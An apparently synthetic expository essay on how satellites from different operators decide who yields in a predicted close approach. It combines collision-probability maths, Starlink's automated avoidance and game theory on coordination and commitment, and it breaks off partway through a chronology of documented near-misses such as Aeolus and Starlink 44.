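# Right of way between autonomous agents of different operators, with satellites as the test case

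## How satellites from different operators come into conflict

Right of way is the right to hold course while another party moves out of the way. A treaty sets out who has it when ships meet at sea. No equivalent exists for satellites, although a collision can destroy both of them and leave debris in orbit for decades. Each satellite's operator, meaning the company, agency or state that controls it and is responsible for its movements, decides alone whether to move it out of another's way. Some large operators now leave that decision to software, so programs written by rival companies and states must settle which of two satellites yields. Researchers who study artificial agents set up the same problem in experiments, but in orbit it arises during ordinary operations.

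Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that there are about 16,000 working spacecraft, more than 10,000 of them in Starlink, the internet network of the American company SpaceX. Dickey, a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, compares their operators to the captains of two ships closing on each other at night in fog. The ships have radar, but their horns and radios are broken, so each captain has to find the other's email address and write. Neither ship can refuel. Unlike ships, satellites travel at around 27,000 kilometers per hour and cannot stop and wait, because their speed is determined by their altitude and the shape of their orbit.

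### From a tracked object to a burn

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The prediction usually starts with the US military, whose radars and telescopes track objects larger than about 10 centimeters in low orbit. Two squadrons of the US Space Force turn the observations into a catalog. Most of the sensors have other duties, according to NASA's handbook for satellite operators (2026), so an operator cannot simply request another look at a worrying object. Tracking also cannot show what a satellite will do next, so the squadrons need an ephemeris from the operator, which is a file of the satellite's predicted positions that may include its planned maneuvers.

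A screening service compares these files with one another and with the catalog, and reports conjunctions to the operators concerned. The Space Force's software draws an imaginary volume around a satellite, moves it along the predicted path and lists whatever enters it. Each entry produces a conjunction data message, the standard warning, which gives both objects' predicted positions and velocities at the time of closest approach, with their uncertainties. The message contains no instructions, so the operator, or a specialist the operator hires, has to judge the danger.

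The usual yardstick is the collision probability, the estimated chance that a given conjunction ends in a collision. The standard calculation merges the two objects' uncertainties into one cloud, views the cloud along the line of their relative motion, and measures how much of it falls inside a disk as wide as both objects together. If the disk is small compared with the cloud, the answer is approximately

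P ≈ (R² / 2σ₁σ₂) · exp[−½(d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂²)]

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the cloud along its two axes, and d₁ and d₂ are the predicted miss distances along those axes. Suppose R is 10 meters and the standard deviations are 100 and 1,000 meters. A predicted direct hit then has a probability of 1 in 2,000. If fresh tracking moves the predicted miss to 300 meters along the narrower axis, the figure drops to about 1 in 180,000. The satellites may not have changed course at all.

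Each operator sets its own action threshold, the collision probability above which it chooses to maneuver. Most use 1 in 10,000, according to *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024). The International Space Station uses 1 in 100,000. SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses Starlink, that its satellites maneuver at 3 in 10 million. At the example's probability of 1 in 180,000, a Starlink satellite would therefore maneuver, while most other operators' satellites would not. Operators may also estimate the probability differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a conjunction for which two analysts agreed that there was a risk but disagreed about how large it was.

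An operator that wants to act has a decision deadline, the last moment at which it can still plan and carry out an avoidance maneuver, a change of orbit made to lower the risk of a collision. Acting well before the deadline takes less fuel because the satellite has more time to move away from its original path. A change of speed of one centimeter per second along the direction of flight shifts a satellite along its orbit by roughly three times that speed multiplied by the time elapsed, or 2.6 kilometers after a day but only about 320 meters after three hours. However, in most conjunctions that cause alarm, the estimated risk falls as new tracking data arrive, so an operator that waits will often find it did not need to move. NASA offers no general rule for choosing between acting early and waiting, and observes that staffing or the disruption from a large burn often determines the choice.

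If the risk persists, the operator designs a burn. NASA's advice is to aim for a probability about thirty times below the threshold, and then to send an ephemeris containing the burn back for another screening, because the new path may run into something else. Only after that does the satellite fire its thruster. (Some satellites have no thruster and turn themselves to catch more or less of the thin upper air, which changes the orbit slowly.)

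A single burn may change a satellite's speed by only a centimeter or so per second, but repeated burns add up. Operators have historically had no way to refuel a satellite, so, as Dickey points out, every dodge uses propellant that would have kept it working longer. A satellite in a network such as Starlink also has an assigned place among its neighbors and may have to burn again to return to it. SpaceX told its regulator that maneuvers carry "considerable cost", without giving a figure. A satellite that photographs the Earth may also miss a picture because it had to move. Nathan Benz, who managed a NASA experiment with small satellites, says in NASA's account of the project that his team occasionally made maneuvers it could have avoided by deciding later, and that some observations cannot wait three days for a satellite to reposition. None of these losses is ruinous, but they are enough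 for each operator to prefer that the other one move.

### When the other object can steer

How hard a conjunction is to resolve depends mostly on the second object. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues distinguish three cases in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*.

The other object may be inert, such as a dead satellite, a spent rocket stage or a fragment. Its path is fairly predictable, and the operator of the working satellite either moves the satellite or accepts the risk. Dickey remarks that debris always has the right of way in this sense.

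An active satellite that cannot steer calls for almost the same response. Its operator may supply better position data than radar can, and should be told what the other side intends to do, but has no decision to make about maneuvering.

If both satellites can steer, each operator's best choice depends on what the other does. Both may stay on course, each expecting the other to move. Or both may move, in which case one burn is wasted at best, and at worst the two cancel out. For example, two satellites in orbits that cross at right angles may be due to reach the crossing point at the same instant. A day ahead, one operator orders a forward burn of one centimeter per second. The burn raises the orbit slightly, so the satellite takes longer to go round and arrives about a third of a second late, which opens a gap of about 1.8 kilometers. If the other operator orders the same burn, both satellites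 are delayed equally and still reach the crossing point at the same time.

Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Better tracking does not solve the problem, because two operators with identical and perfect data could still both order the same burn. They need an agreement in which one operator promises to move and the other promises to keep to its published path until the time of closest approach has passed, because the first has calculated its burn against that path. The second promise is easy to overlook, but without it a routine orbit correction could undo a well-planned avoidance maneuver. It is a commitment, an act that binds an agent to a future choice in a way the other party can rely on.

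Operators mostly reach such agreements by telephone and email, one conjunction at a time. NASA notes that planning and carrying out a maneuver this way can take several days. Even finding out whether a satellite can maneuver takes some cooperation, since Space-Track, the Space Force's data-sharing site, relies on operators to report this for their own satellites and keep the entry current.

### What "autonomous" means on a Starlink satellite

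In the satellite industry, "autonomous" usually means that a satellite calculates, chooses and carries out its own maneuvers on board. Hejduk and colleagues think other operators are affected by whether they receive the satellite's plans in time, not by where it calculates them. A satellite in constant contact with the ground could do its calculations in either place, and no other operator would notice the difference. Newman and Hejduk add a second test, which is whether a human reviews each action.

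Several SpaceX engineers co-wrote the 2023 paper by Hejduk and colleagues, so its description of Starlink's system is firsthand. When the first Starlink satellites launched, SpaceX had no fast link to the screening service or to other operators. Its engineers worked around this by having the Space Force screen an unusually large volume around each satellite. The many conjunction data messages this produces cover everything nearby, including objects that would matter only if the satellite changed course. SpaceX uploads this information to the satellite, which uses it to plan its maneuvers.

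About every ten minutes the onboard software recomputes the satellite's position and looks 48 hours ahead. It checks whether the satellite will drift out of its assigned box or, during a climb or descent, off its prescribed route, and plans burns to correct any error. It then tests the resulting path against the uploaded messages. If the collision risk is too high, the software alters the path and tests it again until the path passes. The satellite sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

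The software can revise any part of the plan that lies more than 12 hours ahead, or more than 3 hours ahead for satellites that are climbing or descending. Only the collision-avoidance part of the system may change anything sooner. Satellites at their working altitude typically fired their thrusters within about five hours of settling a plan, and those in transit within about an hour. Many of these burns are unrelated to collisions. SpaceX had tightened the boxes its satellites must stay within as the network grew, and small corrections had become nearly daily.

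These figures are for 2023. SpaceX's *Stargaze* (2026) describes a tracking system that the company built using its satellites' own star cameras. It reports much faster screening and hourly publication of Starlink's predicted paths, but gives no new values for the ten-minute cycle, the look-ahead or the lock.

The 2023 design works well for avoiding debris because the onboard map stays accurate for long enough. It also works for avoiding satellites with conventional ground control if the two operators have agreed beforehand who moves, as SpaceX and NASA have. But Hejduk and colleagues call conflicts with a second fleet of similar design "simply not resolvable" with the screening then available.

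### Why screening every eight hours comes too late

The Space Force still runs its screening once every eight hours. A plan that just misses one run has to wait for the next, so NASA tells operators of automated satellites to allow 16 hours between submitting a plan and carrying it out.

Suppose two fleets with Starlink's 2023 timings operate at the same altitude. A satellite in the first fleet plans a burn shortly after a screening run has begun and fires five hours later. In those five hours, a satellite in the second fleet recalculates its path about thirty times, each time using data that omits the first satellite's burn. If both satellites detect the same conjunction, both may plan to dodge, and neither operator will learn of the other's plan until the burns are over.

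Publishing plans earlier would not fix this arrangement, because plans are locked only 12 hours before a burn, while screening is allowed up to 16 hours. A burn 20 hours away can be screened in time, but the software may still change it at any of the next several dozen recalculations. Once the plan is locked, the slowest screening can no longer report before the burn. The lock also makes an exception for collision avoidance, so an encounter with the other fleet could still change the plan.

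Agreeing that one fleet always gives way would not be enough either. The favored fleet would still make routine corrections, and if it announced them with equally short notice, one could coincide with the other fleet's avoidance maneuver. Hejduk and colleagues also doubt that a single operator could take on all the work of avoiding collisions once several large automated fleets share the same region.

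SpaceX offers faster screening, free to participating operators and with results typically in less than a minute, according to its *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. The US government's civilian system, TraCSS, had signed up more than 70 satellite operators by August 2026 but was still in pilot mode, according to Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026). The benefit of such systems depends on the data operators share. SpaceX says that Starlink encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026 and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). The company also counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. SpaceX has a platform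 to promote, and the total depends heavily on the distance used to define a close approach, but four hours is much shorter than the interval between Space Force screenings.

In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 meters. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite maneuvered without notice, reducing the expected distance to about 60 meters. According to SpaceX, its star cameras detected the change, and the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance maneuver within an hour of the detection. That account mentions only the Starlink satellite reacting. If the other satellite had carried similar software, it might also have detected the danger and moved again, and quick detection alone would not have determined which satellite should move.

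No body can order either satellite to move. Governments attach conditions to the licenses they grant, but no authority has power over operators from different countries, and a screening service can only inform them. *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* (Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) states that an operator has no obligation to maneuver, to coordinate, or even to answer a warning or another operator's message, whatever the level of risk. Dickey notes that an operator whose email goes unanswered often cannot tell whether the other side has refused, is asleep, or never received it.

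## What game theory says about who should give way

No authority can order a satellite to move, and an operator who contacts another isn't guaranteed a reply, so each has to choose partly by guessing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on others' choices, can show how much is lost through this guessing and which arrangements would make it unnecessary.

### The cost of guessing

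Two operators, A and B, each have a satellite that can steer, and each must move or stay without knowing the other's choice. A maneuver costs an operator c, and a collision costs each of them L. The collision probability is p if neither moves and q if both move without coordinating their burns. If exactly one moves, the risk is small enough to ignore.

| | B moves | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves** | each pays c + qL | A pays c, B pays nothing |
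| **A stays** | A pays nothing, B pays c | each pays pL |

If B moves, A does best to stay. If B stays, A does best to move when pL is greater than c, which means when p is greater than c/L. That ratio is the operator's action threshold. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 behaves as though a collision were 10,000 times as bad as a burn.

Above the threshold, two outcomes are stable. Either A moves and B stays, or B moves and A stays. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither operator could do better by changing only its own choice. Both operators face the same costs, so the costs give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

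There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each operator moves with some probability x. For A to be willing to leave its choice to chance, moving and staying must cost it the same on average. Staying costs pL whenever B also stays. Moving always costs c, plus qL whenever B moves too. So

(1 − x)pL = c + xqL, which gives x = (pL − c) / ((p + q)L)

With illustrative, unmeasured values of c = 1, pL = 10 and qL = 2, x is 9/12, or 0.75. Neither satellite moves in 6.25% of conjunctions, both move in 56.25%, and each operator's expected cost is 2.5. If both operators instead used the same coin flip to decide which satellite moves, each satellite would move half the time and each operator's expected cost would be 0.5.

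Selfishness accounts for almost none of the difference. If the two operators wanted only to minimize their combined bill but still could not communicate, the best probability they could both use would be about 0.79, and each would still pay 2.48.

The result depends heavily on q. If the two burns cancel out, as in the earlier crossing example, qL is 10, and each operator moves 45% of the time and has an expected loss of 5.5. If a double burn carried no collision risk, each would move 90% of the time and have an expected loss of 1.

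The probabilities are easier to accept as a description of how unsure each operator is about what the other's staff or software will decide, since operators don't choose at random whether to make a burn.

### A coin that both can see

The coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). In a retrospective, Forges and Ray (2024) describe a mediator who picks a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The scheme is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

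The satellite coin passes this test. If the coin assigns A to stay, A knows that B is assigned to move, so A loses nothing by staying and would lose 3 by moving. If the coin assigns A to move, A knows that B will stay, so A loses 1 by moving and would lose 10 by staying. B faces the same comparisons. Each operator obeys out of self-interest, so nobody has to enforce the result.

In some games, the players do better when a mediator withholds information from them. In one of Aumann's examples, a device hides part of its result from each player. Both earn 5 on average, while no Nash equilibrium gives both more than about 4.67. Withholding information would gain nothing in the satellite game. At least one operator has to burn fuel, so their combined loss cannot be less than 1, and a public coin toss already achieves that minimum.

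Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments a large majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, although researchers have trouble establishing why.

Instead of tossing a real coin, two operators could use the last digit of a number they both already have, such as the predicted time of closest approach. But that prediction shifts with new tracking, so an operator working from last night's conjunction data message may get a different digit from one working from this morning's. They would also have to agree in advance which of them is heads. Once they have a way to tell themselves apart, though, they hardly need the coin, because they could agree that the operator assigned heads always moves.

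### Letting a difference decide

A difference in launch date, size or catalog number could decide which satellite gives way, but it is hard to get both operators to pick the same difference and interpret it the same way.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied how people coordinate without talking. They look for a focal point, a clue conspicuous enough that each person expects the other to go by it. One of his informal experiments is close to the satellite game. One person gets a blank sheet of paper, and the other gets a sheet marked with an X. The first can write an X or leave the sheet blank, and the second can keep the X or erase it. If exactly one X remains, its holder wins $3 and the other person wins $2. Otherwise neither gets anything.

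Of the 22 people who held the X, 18 kept it. Of the 19 with a blank sheet, 14 left it blank, even though this meant accepting the smaller prize. Schelling thought that leaving things alone was more obvious than changing them. If these people were paired at random, about 65% of the pairs would succeed, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin. That is impressive without any prior agreement, but a failure rate of about a third is far too high for satellites. Leaving things alone could also do harm in orbit, because if both operators do it, their satellites stay on a collision course.

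Extra information can weaken a focal point. Schelling asked people to split a $25 tax between incomes of $100 and $150 without conferring, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added family sizes, spending habits and other details, most chose an equal split. A right-of-way rule that weighed size, fuel, age and mission could have a similar problem, because two operators might weigh those factors differently.

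Operators can avoid much of this by agreeing on a rule beforehand or by developing a habit. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which drew on Schelling's experiments, describes a convention as a pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and would not want to follow otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly agree that conventions are "up to us", meaning that nature does not settle them. Lewis also required that each party want the others to conform. The rule "B moves, A stays" meets this requirement because A wants B to move, and B, having used fuel on a burn, wants A to stay put.

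Lewis's account leaves out arrangements like the coin, where behavior depends on a signal. Skyrms (2023) credits another philosopher, Vanderschraaf, with extending it to cover them, and notes that some leave every party better off than any convention of Lewis's kind. In the satellite game, a fixed rule and a coin both lead to one burn in total, but they differ in who makes it.

Animals settle contests in similar ways, which suggests that conventions do not require much reasoning. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, looked for stable behavior, meaning behavior that natural selection would keep in place once a whole population had adopted it. In their basic contest, an animal can fight or back down, and the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize. If nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable behavior is to fight some of the time. If they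 can tell which of them arrived first, two conventions become stable instead. Either the first arrival fights and the latecomer retreats, or the reverse. The difference does not have to affect which animal would win or how much either wants the prize.

A difference between two animals can settle a contest without a fight, but both have to read it correctly. Male swallowtail butterflies in California gather on hilltops, where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges him. The biologist Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, shutting each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest, presumably because each "owned" the hill. Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that a cue can settle contests even if it is a poor guide to which animal is stronger, but that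 fights become likely when the contestants cannot read it reliably. On this reasoning, a catalog number is a better tie-breaker for satellites than the collision probability because both operators will read the same number, even though it has no bearing on the danger.

An arbitrary tie-breaker is therefore enough for safety, because exactly one satellite moves if both operators know the rule and expect the other to follow it. But the rule can be unfair. Suppose the satellite with the higher catalog number always moves, and two fleets meet 1,000 times a year. If one fleet launched all its satellites before the other, the newer fleet makes all 1,000 burns. It would still obey in each conjunction, because its payoff is −1 if it burns and −10 if it defies the rule. Schelling's blank-sheet holders were in a similar position, and he says that outcomes of this kind are not particularly fair.

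A different rule could split the burns roughly equally by having the satellite with the higher number move when the two numbers add up to an even total, and the one with the lower number move otherwise. The sacrifices would still be unequal if one satellite were short of fuel. An arbitrary rule can also be wasteful. If A loses 1 by making a burn and B loses 5, a rule that makes B move wastes 4 each time, and B will still follow it as long as it would lose more than 5 by staying. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same possibility in animal contests, where a convention that favors the contestant with less to gain can be stable. They thought it unlikely to arise in nature because it could not evolve from a population that ignored the difference, but that obstacle doesn't prevent people from writing such a rule.

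### When one operator is more cautious

Sometimes the operators do not need a tie-breaker because their costs differ. Suppose A's action threshold is 3 in 10 million, B's is 1 in 10,000, and the collision probability is 1 in 100,000. (These thresholds are SpaceX's and that of most other operators.)

The risk is a tenth of B's threshold, so if A stays, B's expected loss from staying is a tenth of its loss from a burn. If A moves, B loses nothing by staying. B therefore stays whatever A does. For A, the risk is about 33 times its threshold, so if it stayed too, its expected loss would be about 33 times its loss from a burn. A's best reply is to move. A moving and B staying is the only equilibrium, and the operators can reach it without a coin toss, a rule or a message, provided A knows B's threshold.

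The less cautious operator gets right of way simply because it is less cautious. An operator that lowers its threshold for maneuvering takes on burns that others would otherwise have shared, and one that wants to save fuel has a reason to announce a high threshold, whether or not it intends to follow it.

Once the risk exceeds both thresholds, B also has a reason to move if A does not, and the original problem returns. In the mixed equilibrium, each operator moves with the probability that makes the other indifferent, so that probability depends on the other's threshold. With p at 1 in 5,000 and q a fifth of that, the cautious A moves about 42% of the time and the less cautious B about 83%. Real operators seem unlikely to behave this way, so the mixed equilibrium is more useful for measuring the loss from a lack of coordination than for predicting who will move. If the estimated risk rises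 gradually, A will probably reach its threshold first and move before B has to consider moving.

### When one operator can wait longer

Operators may also have different decision deadlines. Suppose A must decide a day before closest approach, while B can wait until three hours before.

If A lets its deadline pass, only B can still move. B loses 1 by moving and 10 by staying, so it moves. A can foresee this, so it stays and loses nothing. By this argument, A has the advantage because it has to decide earlier. Schelling makes a similar point in *The Art of Commitment* with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which holds responsible whoever was last able to prevent an accident. He argues that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to the other.

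But to stay put, A has to be very sure that B will move, because A can't correct a mistake after its deadline. If A thinks B will move with probability r, A's expected loss from staying is (1 − r)pL. If A moves, it loses c, assuming B sees the burn and stays put. So A should move unless r is greater than 1 − c/(pL). In the example, A would have to be more than 90% sure that B will move, and if the collision probability is a hundred times A's threshold, more than 99% sure. An operator whose emails have gone unanswered will rarely be that confident, so it will usually move, and B, which could wait longer, will avoid moving after all.

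Waiting can strengthen B's position in another way. Three hours before the closest approach, a burn has to be about eight times as large as one made a day ahead to open the same gap along the orbit. If B's loss from burning grows in proportion, it is now 8, and B will still burn rather than accept an expected loss of 10. An hour later the loss from burning would be 12, and B would do better to take the risk. If A knows that B cannot act until then, A has to move.

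All of this assumes that B finds out in time whether A has moved. When screening runs every eight hours, B may reach its own deadline without knowing and have to guess again.

### Committing to hold course

An operator might try to claim right of way by making itself unable to yield. In the example, if B knows for certain that A cannot move, B will accept a loss of 1 for a burn rather than a loss of 10, and A loses nothing.

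In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains why this kind of weakness can be an advantage. He imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more" won't convince the seller, who knows it is untrue. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than losing the house, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept his price or lose the sale.

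Committing to hold course works only if the commitment is irreversible and the other side can see it. A satellite operator that merely announces it will hold course gains little, because if the deadline arrives and the other satellite has not moved, the operator will still prefer a burn to the risk of a collision, and the other side knows it. To be believed, the operator has to give up the ability to yield or make yielding worse for itself. Schelling describes negotiators who carry instructions they cannot change, and others who stake their reputation in public. Reputation works best for a party with many other negotiations, because a concession in one would weaken its position in the rest. By that reasoning, a fleet with thousands of conjunctions a year could make a policy of never yielding more believable than the owner of a single satellite could. Software that operators cannot override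 in time might also make a commitment believable, and researchers have begun to explore this in experiments with AI agents.

Being hard to reach can have the same effect. In one version of Schelling's experiments, two people had to find each other on a map, but only one knew where the other was. Most people who lacked this information stayed where they were, and nearly all who had it walked the whole way. Schelling noted that this gives people a motive to destroy communication. In the satellite game, with the original figures, A should move unless it thinks B is more than 75% likely to move. An operator that never answers its email will therefore often get right of way, even if it did not plan to.

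The danger is that both parties commit. In Schelling's example, two bargainers send each other binding final offers by post. If the letters cross, both are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no sale. If two satellites both committed, they would hold course and run the full risk p.

The payoff model gives a rough estimate of how often both operators would bind themselves to hold course. Suppose each can do so before learning whether the other has. If only one binds itself, the other moves. If neither does, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, with an expected loss of 2.5 each. An operator then does better by binding itself only if the chance that the other has done so is below about 22%. In equilibrium, each binds itself about 22% of the time, and both do so in about one conjunction in 21. If they can instead fall back on a shared coin toss, with an expected loss of 0.5 each,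 each binds itself about 5% of the time, and both do so in about one conjunction in 360. A good tie-breaker therefore also removes most of the incentive to claim right of way by committing first.

Committing to stay on course is much less dangerous when a rule has already decided who stays. The commitment is then a promise to keep to a published path, which the mover needs anyway. An operator that makes the same promise on its own, before anyone has agreed who moves, is gambling that the other side has not done the same.

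### Which way to move

Who should move is a separate question from which way to move. Two pedestrians meeting in a corridor can pass each other without deciding who gives way if each steps to their own right, because one person's right is the other's left. This depends on a shared habit, and a speaker quoted by SpaceNews pointed out that it may fail in an international airport, where some people are used to giving way to the left.

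Satellites cannot copy the corridor rule directly. On crossing orbits, a rule that every satellite burns forward would be the worst choice, because the two burns cancel. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which each satellite can wait or burn in either direction along its orbit, and some pairs of burns add up while others cancel. A rule about which way to burn therefore has to give the two satellites different instructions, so it needs its own tie-breaker. For example, the satellite with the lower catalog number might always burn forward and the other backward.

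A rule about which way to move makes a double burn harmless and brings q close to zero. In the example, this reduces each operator's expected cost from 2.5 to 1, even if neither knows who will move. It doesn't help in conjunctions where neither satellite moves. A rule about who moves would reduce the expected cost to 0.5, and the mover could then choose either direction as long as the other satellite kept to its path. Settling who moves is therefore more valuable, with a which-way rule as a backup in case both operators think they should move.

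The two operators could also agree to share the maneuver. In a master's thesis, Capus (2023) studied planned double maneuvers and ways for operators to negotiate them. If a burn's cost depends only on its size, two half-size burns in complementary directions cost each operator 0.5, which is the same as the average cost under a coin toss but doesn't depend on chance. If most of the cost comes from interrupting the satellite's work or tying up staff, two half-size burns cost almost as much as two full ones, so it is cheaper for one satellite to make the whole maneuver.

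### The weakest assumptions

The model assumes that both operators see the same risk, know each other's costs and act rationally. The first assumption is probably the weakest. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) says collision probabilities are often unreliable because observations are scarce and much about a conjunction remains unknown. In the worked example of the standard formula, moving the predicted miss by 300 meters changed the collision probability ninetyfold, so two operators with slightly different tracking data can easily disagree about the risk.

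The result about thresholds can fail when the two agents estimate the collision risk differently. Suppose the thresholds are again 3 in 10 million for A and 1 in 10,000 for B. If A estimates the risk at 1 in 20,000, it concludes that B will stay, and it makes an avoidance burn. If B estimates the risk at 1 in 2,000, well above its own threshold, and is not sure that A will act, it burns too. With the opposite error, neither moves, because B estimates the risk at 1 in 20,000 and leaves the burn to A, whose own estimate of 1 in 5 million is below its threshold. Agreed tie-breakers that use fixed facts are more reliable, although the operators still need to agree that a conjunction is serious enough for the rule to apply.

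The assumption that costs are known is also doubtful. Operators rarely publish what a burn or a lost satellite is worth to them, and the threshold at which they maneuver is only a rough substitute. SpaceX mass-produces its satellites and still uses a far lower threshold than most operators, so the ratio c/L must reflect more than the price of the hardware. L also leaves out losses to other operators at that altitude, all of whom may have to dodge the debris from a collision. Even a perfectly coordinated pair may therefore accept more risk than the others would like.

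Game theory's assumption that both sides are rational may be less of a problem than it seems. Many operators, and all automated satellites, follow fixed procedures and do not reason about what the other side expects. If a satellite always burns above a certain risk, another operator that knows this can plan around it. But if two satellites follow that same procedure and neither operator knows the other's, both will burn every time the risk exceeds the threshold.

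## Documented coordination failures between operators

Few public records show what happens when nobody has settled which operator's satellite should move. The clearest cases are six close passes between 2019 and 2025. Each involved a Starlink satellite, and none ended in a collision.

In the most famous collision between satellites, in February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, struck Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had stopped working more than a decade earlier. The collision left some two thousand pieces of debris large enough to track. It was not a coordination failure between operators, because Cosmos 2251 could not steer. Iridium needed only a good enough warning, not an agreement about who would move. Ten years later, debris still accounted for 90% of the European Space Agency's avoidance maneuvers (ESA, 2019).

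| Close pass | What failed | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Aeolus and Starlink 44, September 2019 | A message went unread | Aeolus |
| OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546, April 2021 | The operators had different risk estimates, and OneWeb could not predict Starlink's automation | OneWeb-0178 |
| China's space station and Starlink-1095, July 2021 | The operators had no direct channel | The station, and apparently Starlink-1095 too |
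| China's space station and Starlink-2305, October 2021 | The operators had no direct channel, and China did not know the satellite's plans | The station |
| A Starlink satellite and an unnamed operator's satellite, late 2025 | The other operator did not announce a maneuver | The Starlink satellite, in response |
| Starlink-6079 and a newly launched satellite, December 2025 | SpaceX had no usable path for the new satellite | Apparently neither |

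### An unread message

Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, flew so low that its controllers had never had to dodge anything, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. In May 2019, SpaceX launched the first 60 Starlink satellites. It lowered two of them to test their propulsion, and one, Starlink 44, descended from 550 kilometers to about 310, which brought it close to Aeolus.

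In late August, American tracking data indicated a conjunction at 11:02 UTC on Monday, September 2. ESA contacted the Starlink team on Wednesday, August 28, and within a day the team answered that it had no plan to act at that point. On Thursday evening the collision probability passed ESA's action threshold of 1 in 10,000 for the first time, and ESA prepared a maneuver. By Sunday the estimate had risen to about 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters at 10:14, 10:17 and 10:18 on Monday, half an orbit before the predicted encounter. A forward burn raises an orbit most on the opposite side of the Earth, so this timing gained the most height for the fuel used. To gain the 350 meters ESA wanted, the satellite needed a total change of speed of roughly ten centimeters per second.

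SpaceX said in a statement the next day, which appears in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, that its last email exchange with the Aeolus team was on August 28, when the probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000. Later US Air Force updates put it at 1.69 in 1,000, or about 1 in 590. ESA wrote again, but a fault in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages. David Goldstein of SpaceX later said the long Labor Day weekend also contributed.

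The two accounts differ over what happened on August 28. ESA says SpaceX had no plan to act, while SpaceX says both sides "determined a maneuver was not necessary". These descriptions are compatible, because the estimated collision probability that day was a fifth of ESA's own threshold, so ESA's rules gave it no reason to move either. By both operators' accounts, SpaceX answered before the probability passed the threshold, so the dates do not support the harsher version that circulated at the time. The Space Review mentions a news report, based on unnamed sources, that SpaceX had "refused" to move. ROOM's *A near miss as ESA and SpaceX satellites nearly collide* (2019) blurs the order of events, so that SpaceX seems to decline after the threshold had been passed. Neither operator's account mentions ESA asking SpaceX to move.

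ESA wrote that early contact had let it act later knowing that Starlink 44 would stay where the models predicted, which seems generous. SpaceX had said only that it had no plans yet, and that answer was several days old when Aeolus fired its thrusters. SpaceX also said that if its operator had seen the later messages, the two teams would have discussed which satellite should move, so it had not promised to hold course. Starlink 44 held course because nobody at SpaceX was reading the messages. SpaceX had also disabled automatic avoidance on the satellite, because it was using the system only on satellites in their working orbits. If the system had been on and the paging fault had still occurred, Starlink 44 might have planned its own avoidance maneuver while ESA's plan went unread.

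Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said of the episode in 2019 that "no one was at fault". In April 2021 ESA's director of operations, Rolf Densing, called it a close call in which coordination "did not work very well", though he told reporters that SpaceX had been very cooperative since, according to SpaceNews. SpaceX has also lowered its threshold for moving a satellite. The collision probability estimated on August 28 was below the 1 in 10,000 that the company then cited as the industry standard, but about seventy times the 3 in 10 million it uses now. Under today's policy, a Starlink satellite would probably have moved before ESA had to make a decision.

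Both organizations concluded that operators could not keep settling such cases through individual emails. Neither concluded that operators needed a fixed rule about who yields, and at a conference that month Steph Earle, who led space traffic work at the US Federal Aviation Administration, argued against imposing one yet. He said that when both satellites can steer, the two operators are best placed to find the more efficient move. His argument assumes that the operators can reach each other.

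### Different estimates of the same risk

In the next case, messages arrived within minutes, but the operators still had trouble coordinating. OneWeb, a British rival of Starlink, launched 36 satellites on March 25, 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was due to pass Starlink-1546 at an altitude of about 450 kilometers while climbing to its working orbit. OneWeb said the Space Force's tracking squadron warned it on March 30 that the two satellites would pass about 60 meters apart on April 3, with a 1.3% chance of a collision.

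The most detailed account is a chronology that Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, sent to the Federal Communications Commission on April 20, after the regulator met with SpaceX and OneWeb. According to the chronology, OneWeb first emailed at 18:26 UTC on April 1, and SpaceX replied within minutes that its satellite could maneuver. The next day SpaceX explained that Starlink satellites moved when the collision probability exceeded 1 in 100,000, usually about 12 hours before closest approach and with a single burn along the orbit.

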